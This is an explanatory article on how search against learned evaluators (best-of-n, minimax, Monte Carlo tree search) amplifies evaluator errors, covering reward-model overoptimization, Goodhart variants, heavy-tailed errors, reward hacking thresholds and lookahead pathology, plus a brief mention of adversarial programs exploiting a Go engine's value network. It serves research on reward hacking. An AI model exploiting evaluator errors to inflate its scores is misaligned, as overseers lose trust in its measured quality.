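# Runtime search and errors in learned evaluators

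## What are a learned evaluator, a runtime search and an amortized policy?

Many AI systems make a decision by generating several options, scoring each with a trained model and keeping the one with the highest score. Game programs pick moves this way, and language models can pick answers this way. The scoring model is a *learned evaluator*, and generating and comparing options when the system needs to decide is *runtime search*. Learned evaluators make mistakes, so the search sometimes finds a good option and sometimes one that the evaluator overrates. Developers can also use the evaluator during training to shape a network that then answers directly, without comparing options. Some AI safety writers think such a network is less exposed to the evaluator's mistakes than a search is.

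In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a language model write 100 solutions to each problem in a test set. A second model, trained to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, scored every solution, and the top one was returned. In one problem, Jeff and Brad divide $100, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. Jeff should get $80, but the top solution from the 6-billion-parameter models gave Brad the whole $100 and Jeff $400. The example doesn't show whether any of the other 99 solutions was right. If one was, the scoring model ranked it too low. If none was, the scoring model still gave its highest score to a solution in which Jeff's share was four times the total being divided.

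With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter model plus selection slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote one answer per problem. Searching against the evaluator therefore helped a lot on average, even though the evaluator was sometimes wrong.

### Learned evaluators and their mistakes

Three kinds of learned evaluator are common. A *value network* takes a position in a game and returns an estimate of how well the player will do from there. A *verifier* takes a problem and a proposed solution and returns the probability that the solution is correct. A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is.

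A learned evaluator inherits weaknesses from its training data. To train their verifier, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to every training problem and labelled each by its final answer alone. A solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning therefore counted as correct, and the verifier learned from that label.

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues paid people to read a Reddit post with two summaries and choose the better one. They then trained a model r to minimize

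−log σ( r(x, better) − r(x, worse) )

where x is the post and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the difference between the two scores towards the log odds that a person would choose the first summary. Only differences count, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on pairs of summaries in which they had deliberately made one worse. In one test, they added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. The reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered summary higher about two thirds of the time, presumably because many other Reddit posts end by asking for advice. The 6.7-billion-parameter model got about three quarters of these pairs right. But when the pair was a post's title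 and the same title printed twice, the larger model scored the single title higher in only 58% of cases, compared with 85% for the smaller model.

Some of a learned evaluator's errors come from the labels it is trained on. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained reward models that reached 60 to 75% accuracy on validation data, where guessing would get 50%. They wrote that human annotators usually agree with each other at a rate in the same range.

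The score a system optimizes is the *proxy reward*, and the true quality of its output is the *gold reward*. Human judgments of true quality are expensive, so experimenters often use a substitute. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could query the gold model as often as they liked, so they could track both scores while optimizing the proxy. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

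Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of this set-up is that the gold model may itself differ from what people want. The experiment can't detect that difference because it treats the gold model as the truth.

### Searching at decision time, or training beforehand

Runtime search can be written in one line:

y = argmax r(x, y′), over the candidates y′

where argmax means "whichever candidate makes the score largest". The simplest version is *best-of-n sampling*: draw n responses from a model independently, score them all, return the one with the highest proxy reward. Tree search in games is more elaborate, because it builds options move by move and scores unfinished ones, but it too compares options when the decision is due. The evaluator takes part in every single decision, and a larger computing budget buys more candidates to compare.

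Coste and colleagues used values of n up to 12,500. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, their system returned the response that a single reward model scored highest out of 12,500. That response correctly named Sea-Tac, then mentioned a direct flight from San Francisco "available on up to dates".

An *amortized policy* is a trained network that maps an input directly to an output. It is called amortized because training spreads the computation used for optimization over all later inputs. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) traces the term to variational inference, a branch of statistics in which one fits an approximate probability distribution by optimization. In one of the tutorial's examples, a trained network handled a batch of 1,024 optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Amos calls a model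 *fully amortized* if it does not access the objective when it produces an answer. For an amortized policy the objective is the evaluator's score, so the policy does not need the evaluator after training.

In writing on AI safety these two arrangements go by the names *direct optimization* and *amortized optimization*. Side by side:

- Direct: for each new x, compute y = argmax r(x, y′) over outputs y′.
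- Amortized: once, in training, choose parameters θ so that the function f_θ does well on average over many inputs. Afterwards, for each new x, compute y = f_θ(x).

A direct optimizer maximizes over outputs at decision time, while an amortized optimizer maximizes over parameters beforehand and then evaluates a fixed function.

Amos distinguishes training an amortized policy to match known solutions from training it to optimize the objective itself. A network trained to copy human-written answers is not optimized for any evaluator's score, while one trained to raise a reward model's score is optimized for little else. A claim about amortized policies in general has to hold for both.

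The standard way of pushing up the score is *reinforcement learning*, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy slightly so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Then the cycle repeats, thousands of times. Stiennon and colleagues did not maximize the reward model's score alone. They maximized

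r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of a penalty on moving away from π₀. They gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to the sort on which the reward model was trained.

This objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) use in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so any error in the evaluator's score is divided by β and then exponentiated. If the reward model overrates a response by 0.5 and β is 0.1, the response becomes about 148 times as likely, relative to the others, as it would be with a correct score. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, and how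 closely must be measured.

Few working systems use only runtime search or only an amortized policy. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, combined a tree search with a trained policy network that suggested promising moves and a value network that helped judge positions. Best-of-n is also a mixture, because its candidates come from a trained language model. Search outputs can also become training data. Beirami and colleagues point out that Meta used best-of-n outputs to fine-tune Llama 2 further. Amos calls models *semi-amortized* if they still use the objective while producing an answer, typically by improving a first guess step by step.

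### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is commonly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975, and his own version, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone puts pressure on it to control something. Here, the regularity is that responses with a high proxy reward tend to have a high gold reward, and either search or training can supply the pressure.

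"Collapse" could mean that optimizing the measure further becomes useless for the true goal, or that it does harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the first case a *weak* Goodhart's law and the second a *strong* one. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, roughly on how often very large errors occur. Overoptimization is the strong case. If an evaluator's errors produced only the weak case, further optimization would waste computing time but do no other harm.

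### Measuring how far optimization has moved a model

To compare light optimization with heavy, researchers need a scale. The usual one is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the distribution of outputs after optimization, q, and the distribution before it, p:

KL(q‖p) = the average, over outputs y drawn from q, of log[ q(y) / p(y) ]

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero for identical distributions. If a model used to give two answers with equal probability and now always gives the first, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

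For best-of-n sampling there is a well-known formula, which Stiennon and colleagues gave in a footnote and both Gao and colleagues and Coste and colleagues used:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

To derive the formula, we give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's responses that score no higher. For a single draw, u is uniform, with density 1. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The log of the ratio of the winner's density to the single draw's is log n + (n−1)·log u. The winner's average value of log u is −1/n, so the average log ratio is log n − (n−1)/n, which is the formula.

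| n | KL from the formula (nats) | Chance that the winner outscores one fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% |

The last column is n/(n+1), because each of n+1 independent draws has the same chance of scoring highest. This applies to the proxy reward and is not guaranteed to hold for the gold reward. Each additional nat of distance takes nearly three times as many samples, so experiments with best-of-n rarely get much beyond 10 nats.

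The derivation assumes that no two draws coincide, but for years people quoted the formula as an equality without mentioning this assumption. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound. Their counterexample to equality is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. At most, best-of-n returns the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.91 at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n.

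For long responses the correction is usually tiny. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ. A paragraph of text sampled with ordinary randomness may well have a probability far below one in a trillion, and with δ at one in a trillion the error is less than 0.01 nats even for n = 60,000. For short answers, such as those to multiple-choice questions, or for a model that keeps repeating itself, the formula still gives an upper bound, but it may be far above the true divergence.

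Gao and colleagues also advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimization, such as search and training. A policy can drift in directions unrelated to reward, which adds nats without changing either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding few nats. They suggest the proxy reward as another possible measure, since both methods optimize it.

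Does runtime search find an evaluator's errors faster than training against the same evaluator does? The answer may depend on whether one counts in nats, proxy reward or computing time. Which method finds more errors is a separate question. Best-of-n can only choose among responses that the original model would plausibly write, so it might find some errors early and never get near others. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced, so a long enough run can end up far from anything the original model would have written.

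## Why does choosing the best-scored option select for errors?

An option can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, so picking the highest score favours both quality and overrating. Some kinds of error only leave the winner worse than its score suggests, while others make the result worse as the search gets larger.

### The optimizer's curse

An option's score is its quality plus an error. If the evaluator is unbiased, the error averages zero for any option named in advance, but it still averages more than zero for the option with the highest score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst might estimate the value of several ways to develop an oil field and recommend the one with the highest estimate. A client who always takes the recommendation will, on average, get less value than estimated,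 even though every estimate was unbiased.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let w be the option with the highest score and b the option with the highest quality. Then

score(w) − quality(w) ≥ score(w) − quality(b) ≥ score(b) − quality(b)

The first step holds because b is at least as good as w, and the second because w scores at least as high as b. The last expression is the error on b, which averages zero because b doesn't depend on the scores. The winner's error must therefore average zero or more. The proof doesn't assume that the errors are independent or follow any particular distribution.

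The average error in the highest estimate depends partly on the number of options. Smith and Winkler considered three options, each with a true value of zero and an independent, normally distributed estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averaged 0.85, all of it error. With ten options, it averaged 1.54.

Equal options are the worst case. If one option is clearly better than the rest, it usually wins on merit, and its own error is unbiased. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. At Δ = 1 the best option wins 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. At Δ = 3 it wins 98% of the time and the disappointment is 0.07. (The original paper had 0.22 for the first of these disappointments, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

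Shared errors also reduce the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler describe two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high 75% of the time, because only one of the two needs to be too high. If the errors always match, the winner's estimate is too high half the time and too low the other half, so it is right on average. Best-of-n sampling is therefore harmed by reward model errors that differ between candidates, but not by a reward model that overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount.

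### How much of a high score is quality?

Gao and colleagues give a formula for the quality one should expect behind a given score. Let X be the gold reward and Z the evaluator's error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. If X and Z are independent and both normally distributed, then

E[ X | X + Z = s ] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where E means the average, Var the variance, and the bar "given that". Only part of the amount by which a score exceeds the average reflects quality, and that part is quality's share of the total variance. The formula is also approximately right if X is normal and Z is any sufficiently small bounded error.

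If quality and error are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the fraction is one half. This also follows from symmetry, because if we know only the sum of two interchangeable quantities, we should expect each to be half of it.

The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 independent standard normal draws averages 2.51. Multiplying by 1.41 gives an expected top score of 3.55, and halving that gives an expected quality of 1.77. For n = 10 the same steps give 2.18 and 1.09.

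A perfect evaluator would have found an output of quality 2.51, on average, among the same 100 candidates. Since the largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, the noisy evaluator needs 100 candidates to do what a perfect one does with 16. That wastes a lot of computation, but going from 10 candidates to 100 still raised the expected quality by 0.68, so it isn't overoptimization.

More generally, if m(n) is the average of the largest of n standard normal draws, best-of-n returns an output whose quality exceeds the average by

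m(n) · Var(X) / √( Var(X) + Var(Z) )

Since m(n) keeps growing with n, so does the expected quality, however large the error variance. With an error variance of 4 instead of 1, the best-scored of 100 options would have an expected score of 5.61 and an expected quality of only 1.12, but the best-scored of 1,000 would still have a higher expected quality. Independent normal errors make the chosen option worse than its score suggests, but they never make a larger search worse on average than a smaller one. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion and infer that, since gold reward fell in their experiments, something other than this kind of error must have been involved.

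Correcting the scores with the formula before choosing can make the forecast more accurate without changing which option the system chooses. Smith and Winkler recommend a similar correction for decision analysis. They combine each estimate with a prior belief about the option's value and choose by the result. Under their assumptions, this removes the curse. But if every option has the same prior and the same error variance, the correction shrinks every score by the same fraction, so the same option still wins.

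The correction changes the choice when the evaluator is less reliable on some options than on others. Suppose option A scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and option B scores 4 with an error variance of 4. If quality is standard normal, the corrected scores are 1.5 for A and 0.8 for B, so A is the better choice despite its lower original score. Uncorrected search picks B, and it tends to favour the options on which the evaluator is least reliable. *Embedded Agency* describes this sort of error as seemingly the easiest to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". Ben-Haim cautions that somebody has to supply the probability distributions.

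### When a larger search makes the result worse

Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is worthless, but the evaluator scores it above everything else. Best-of-n then returns a worthless output whenever the n candidates include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. To see the effect on quality, suppose the other outputs behave as in the standard normal example, and count a worthless output as 0, the quality of an average draw.

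| n | Expected quality with normal errors only | Chance of returning a worthless output | Expected quality with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

As the number of candidates grows, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the expected quality peaks between 100 and 200 candidates and then falls back to the level of a single random draw. Quality would fall below that level if worthless outputs were worse than an average draw, as they usually would be.

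This evaluator would look very good in an ordinary test. A developer who checked it on 500 random outputs would have about a 61% chance of seeing none of the worthless ones. Average accuracy on random outputs measures how the evaluator performs at n = 1, whereas a search with n = 1,000 depends on the top thousandth of the ranking. If the developer made the worthless outputs ten times rarer, the same problem would appear at about ten times as many samples.

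The two examples differ in how error relates to quality. In the first, a higher score always means higher expected quality. In the second, that's true for most of the score range but false at the very top, where the search ends up.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimizing a measure can break its connection with the goal.

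The effect in the normal example is called *regressional Goodhart*. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, which is only imperfectly correlated with ability. Manheim and Garrabrant say this variant can't be avoided as long as the measure is inexact.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those where people observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. One cause is a simplification that fits ordinary cases well and extreme ones badly. Another is that the relationship itself changes at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so measured wind speed relates differently to damage at the highest readings. Gao and colleagues give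 an example closer to language models, in which longer answers are always better in the training data. The reward model may then learn that length is good without limit, and selection will favour answers well past the length at which extra words stop helping. The worthless outputs in the table are also an extremal case.

*Causal Goodhart* requires an intervention. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. Less crudely, the teacher could train general test-taking skills, which raises the scores on two tests but weakens the correlation between them.

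*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another agent with different goals. In the "cobra effect" story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras for the reward.

Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, best-of-n sampling can cause regressional and extremal effects but not causal ones, because it only selects from outputs that the model has already produced. Gao and colleagues use the terms slightly differently. In their example, informative answers tend to be both long and good, and a reward model learns to favor length. Selecting long answers may then fail to give informative ones, and they call this causal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant would classify it as regressional or extremal, because nobody intervened to make an answer longer. The label makes little practical difference, since Gao and colleagues expect the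 effect to look like regressional Goodhart in their data.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, and treats its models as too weak for adversarial Goodhart. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments don't prove it. The regression formula rules out independent normal errors as the whole explanation, but several other patterns of error could produce a fall.

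### Heavy-tailed errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang separate weak and strong Goodhart's laws by the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how this tail also matters for reward models. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while a distribution in which that probability falls as 1/x³ is heavy-tailed.

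Suppose an output's score is the sum of its quality and an error, the score is 20, and quality is standard normal. If the error is also standard normal, the most likely explanation is a quality of 10 and an error of 10. That combination is extremely rare, but a 20 and a 0 is far rarer. If instead the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, an error above 20 occurs once in 8,000 outputs, while a quality above 20 has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁹. The output then almost certainly has ordinary quality and a huge error, and this becomes more certain as the score rises.

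Two of their theorems deal with keeping only outputs that score above a threshold t, which is close to what best-of-n does as n grows. Both assume that quality and error are independent.

- If the errors are heavy-tailed, then as t rises the expected quality returns to the average of the original model. Here the theorem needs a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails, called subexponential: when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. Quality must also have a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail than the error.
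- If the errors are light-tailed, in a sense slightly stricter than usual, and quality has a finite average but no upper limit, then the expected quality grows without limit as t rises.

Kwa and colleagues call the first outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, though in this theorem the outputs end up no worse than they would be without any optimization. Quality falls below that level only if the errors favour bad outputs in particular.

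Both theorems describe the limit, and results can be quite different at smaller sample sizes. Suppose an evaluator is perfect except that it adds 10 points to 1 output in 1,000 at random. Its errors are bounded and independent of quality, so their tail is about as harmless as possible. If quality is standard normal, best-of-100 returns an expected quality of about 2.3, but best-of-3,000 returns only about 0.9, because the selected output is usually one of the few that got the bonus. At n = 100,000, there are about 100 such outputs to choose from, and the expected quality is back at 2.5. Light tails and independence guarantee a good result eventually, but a developer may run out of computing power first.

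Heavy tails also make the KL divergence penalty that developers use in training less effective. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. Suppose the reward is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³, which gives an average of 1.5. If the policy is changed so that the reward exceeds 1,000 once in 1,000 responses rather than once in a billion, the average roughly doubles to 3.0, and the KL divergence is about 0.013 nats. If the reward instead exceeds a million once in a million responses, rather than once in a billion billion, the average rises by the same amount with a divergence of only about 0.00003 nats. This is impossible with a light-tailed reward, because a bound on the divergence also bounds the average.

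The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may never find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, are heavy-tailed. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each, and also had the larger one score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also ran an optimizer to search for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The sequences it found were so improbable under the chat model that producing them 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is decent evidence against extreme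 tails in those two models. However, the tests measured the reward, not its error, which nobody can observe directly, and a stronger optimizer might have found something worse.

Light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't produce a lasting decline, yet Gao and colleagues observed a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, because responses that a reward model badly overrates may have features that people dislike. They also allow that the reward models Gao and colleagues used might have had heavier-tailed errors.

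Independence turns out to be hard to weaken. In their counterexample, quality is standard normal. For outputs with quality between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and for all others it is zero. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, which sounds safe enough. But an output with a very high score is almost certainly a mediocre one with a big error, since the outstanding outputs get no help from error and are much rarer. Expected quality therefore stays bounded however hard one selects. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It works out at 1, because within the mediocre range the better outputs need less error to reach a given score, but the argument survives.)

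### Does gold reward turn only once?

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) ask what shapes the curve of gold reward against n can take. They replace each response's proxy reward by its rank between 0 and 1, the same device that gave the KL formula for best-of-n. Raising n shifts the winner's rank smoothly towards the top. Their theorem states that for any bounded, non-negative gold reward, the expected gold reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction only or has exactly one turning point. There are four regimes:

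- monotonic improvement, where gold reward keeps rising with n
- reward hacking, where it rises and then falls
- reward grokking, where it falls and then rises
- immediate decline, where any selection at all makes things worse

The paper calls the turning point in the reward hacking regime the *hacking threshold* and proposes an algorithm for finding it. The theorem would be useful to a developer who has seen gold reward start to fall, since it implies that no larger n will make the reward rise again.

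As worded, however, the theorem is too general. Suppose a response's gold reward is 1 if its proxy rank is between the 80th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%, and 0 otherwise. This reward is bounded and non-negative. Its expected value is 0.19 for a single draw, 0.81 at n = 20, 0.10 at n = 1,000 and almost 1 at n = 100,000, so it changes direction twice. The evaluator that adds 10-point bonuses at random behaves similarly.

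The conclusion does hold if average gold reward, plotted against proxy rank, itself changes direction at most once. This is plausible for many evaluators. An evaluator that works well on ordinary responses and fails on the most extreme ones meets the condition, as does the case of worthless outputs in the table above.

Given that condition, gold reward rises at first if it is positively correlated with the logarithm of the proxy rank, as it will be for any evaluator worth using. Whether it later falls depends on the top of the ranking, because best-of-n increasingly selects from there as n grows. If the top-ranked responses are worse than those a moderate n already selects, gold reward must eventually fall. The theorem, which the paper titles "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", nevertheless allows steady improvement, which an evaluator that ranks its best responses correctly would produce.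 *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies how proxy rank corresponds to true utility within a fixed pool of candidates.

### Maximizing without limit

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model an agent that knows its environment exactly and picks, from all possible policies, the one with the highest expected proxy reward. They analyze how many bits of information the proxy reward contains about the true one, without assuming anything about the tails of the errors. If a designer conveys preferences in a message of k bits, such as a compressed set of human comparisons, the proxy can't contain more than k bits of information about the true reward.

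Marklund and colleagues compare two robots designed without any knowledge of what people value. A robot controlled by a randomly initialized network will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly initialized *reward function* will do everything it can to bring about some arbitrary state of the world, which probably contains nothing people value. They count an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between these two cases. Under their conditions, a very capable agent avoids catastrophe only if the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount also avoids catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes.

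So the model has the same rise and fall as the table of worthless outputs, but it ends much worse. This result depends heavily on the premise that optimizing an arbitrary goal is far worse than doing nothing, which is believable for an agent that can rearrange the world but much less so for a system that picks one paragraph out of 10,000. The model also covers only rewards that depend on outcomes, so it doesn't apply to an objective that scores the agent's actions directly, such as imitating what a person would do. No existing search maximizes exactly, either. Best-of-n chooses only from what the original model writes, and a game program examines a tiny part of the tree of possible moves.

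## Does deeper game-tree search correct a flawed value network or amplify its errors?

Unlike best-of-n sampling, which scores each candidate once and treats the score as final, a game program can check a promising move before playing it by examining the opponent's replies and scoring the positions that follow. In chess and Go, looking further ahead usually makes a program stronger, even though its evaluator makes mistakes. But researchers have built artificial games in which looking further ahead makes decisions worse, and others have trained weak Go programs that beat a superhuman one by leading it into positions that its value network misjudges.

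### Minimax

A *lookahead search* builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. The evaluator scores the leaves, which are the positions where the tree stops, and the search works back from those scores to choose a move. *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (2012) cites Judea Pearl, who wrote that "almost all game-playing programs" use this strategy.

*Minimax* is the classic way of working back. It gives a position the value of the best next position for the program when it is the program's turn, and the value of the worst one for the program when it is the opponent's. Chess programs have traditionally computed this with *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips branches that can't affect the result.

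Suppose the program must choose between two legal moves, and the evaluator misjudges each resulting position 10% of the time, independently of the other.

- If both moves lose, the search calls the position a win whenever at least one judgement is wrong. That happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time.
- If one move wins, the search misses the win when it misjudges the winning move and judges the losing one correctly, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time.
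- If both moves win, the search misses the win only when both judgements are wrong, 0.1² = 1% of the time.

Taking the maximum therefore produces more false wins and fewer missed ones. With 30 losing moves instead of two, the evaluator mistakes at least one for a win 96% of the time, an example of the optimizer's curse. On the opponent's turn, taking the minimum does the reverse, because it favours positions that the evaluator underrates. Over many turns the errors can grow or shrink, depending on how many good moves a typical position offers.

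### Lookahead pathology

*Research Re* (2024) mentions several studies in which deeper search went together with better play, but deeper search can also lead to worse decisions, an effect now known as *lookahead pathology*. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, trace its discovery to Beal (1980), Nau (1982) and Pearl (1983), who found it in minimax searches of artificial board-splitting games. In such a game, the designer fixes each final position as a win or a loss independently of the others, so a position gives little information about its neighbours.

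Repeating the one-step calculation shows how pathology can arise. Suppose every position has two moves, every winning position has exactly one winning move, and the evaluator misjudges 10% of leaves independently. The program is in a winning position and chooses at random if both moves look equally good. The middle column below gives the program's chance of choosing the winning move.

| Moves searched ahead | No results known for certain | Half of all positions recognized exactly |
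|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 73.2% | 98.8% |
| 7 | 63.7% | 99.4% |

A program that used its evaluator's initial scores would win more often than one that searched seven moves ahead. Deeper search helps in the right-hand column, where the only change is that the search identifies the true result of a random half of the positions at every level of the tree. Without such identification, small errors in this model grow by a factor of about √2 per move, so they shrink toward zero with depth if the search identifies the true result of more than about 29% of positions.

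*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013; written in the 1980s) describes running one game program with two evaluators. Searching deeper made decisions worse, an effect called pathology, when the evaluator recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognized them at various levels.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also summarize a 2010 study by Nau and colleagues, which tried to reconcile the competing explanations. It identified three factors that make pathology worse:

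- **A high branching factor**, meaning many moves per position. This is why the 19% above became 96%.
- **Low local similarity**, meaning little correlation between the true values of nearby positions. In the opposite extreme, where every position in the tree has the same winner, four steps of minimax reduce a 10% error rate to below 1%.
- **Low granularity**, meaning that the evaluator has few distinct scores. A two-valued evaluator produces many ties, and the program then has to guess.

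Nau and colleagues found that pathology wasn't widespread in real games, though it occurred in some sub-games of chess and some variations of the board game kalah. Real positions usually resemble their neighbours, so a player who is a queen ahead is normally still ahead one move later.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, does not use minimax. It uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, as does KataGo, an open-source Go program with a similar design. A single neural network has a *policy head*, which gives each legal move a probability, and a *value head*, which serves as the value network. The search adds positions to its tree one at a time:

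1. It walks down the tree from the current position. On the program's turn it takes the move c with the largest value of

   V̄(c) + α · p(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

   where V̄(c) is the average value of all positions examined after that move, p(c) is the policy head's probability for it, n(c) is the number of positions examined after it, N is the same count for the position before it, and α controls how much the search explores. On the opponent's turn it subtracts the second term and takes the smallest result.
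2. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position and scores it with the value head. If the game is over, it uses the actual result.
3. It updates the averages and counts along the path and starts again from the top.

When its visit budget runs out, the program plays the most-visited move (*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, 2020). During training, the policy head learns to reproduce the search's visit counts, and the value head learns to predict who won (*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, 2026). The policy head alone is therefore an amortized policy, which approximates the result of a search without running one.

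Minimax passes a single leaf's score up to the root, whereas AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search averages the scores of all the positions it has examined. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, argues that averaging tends to cancel a neural network's errors, while minimax carries the largest ones to the root. If 100 leaves have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average of those errors has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the largest error is 2.51 on average. However, averaging can't remove an error that all the positions share.

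Averaging also makes the search slower to react. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) points out that an average can mislead when only one line of play wins, because the other lines lower it. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) analyzes an extreme case where one of two opening moves carries a misleading reward of α, the policy head gives no guidance, and the real reward comes after the other move. If the search must examine m positions after the correct move before it finds the real reward, it needs at least about (αm)² visits in total, which is 25 million for α = 0.5 and m = 10,000.

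Minimax with a learned evaluator can also work well. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) describes Athénan, a minimax-based program, as much more efficient than AlphaZero, but the claim comes from Athénan's developers.

### Can averaging prevent pathology?

Nguyen and Ramanujan tested this with artificial games built from the top down. In each position where the player to move can win, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the *critical rate*. This rate ranges from 0, where no move is a mistake, to 1, where every winning position has exactly one winning move. They scored each position by drawing at random from the scores that the chess program Stockfish gives, without looking ahead, to won or lost chess positions. For each setting, they generated 500 games that were 50 moves deep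 and ran a standard Monte Carlo tree search with 10 to 100,000 visits.

At γ = 1, more search led to worse decisions for every branching factor, evaluator and exploration setting tested. At γ = 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and the search explored widely. At γ = 0.5, it almost disappeared. Alpha-beta minimax showed a similar pathology in these games, particularly when γ was 0.7 or more.

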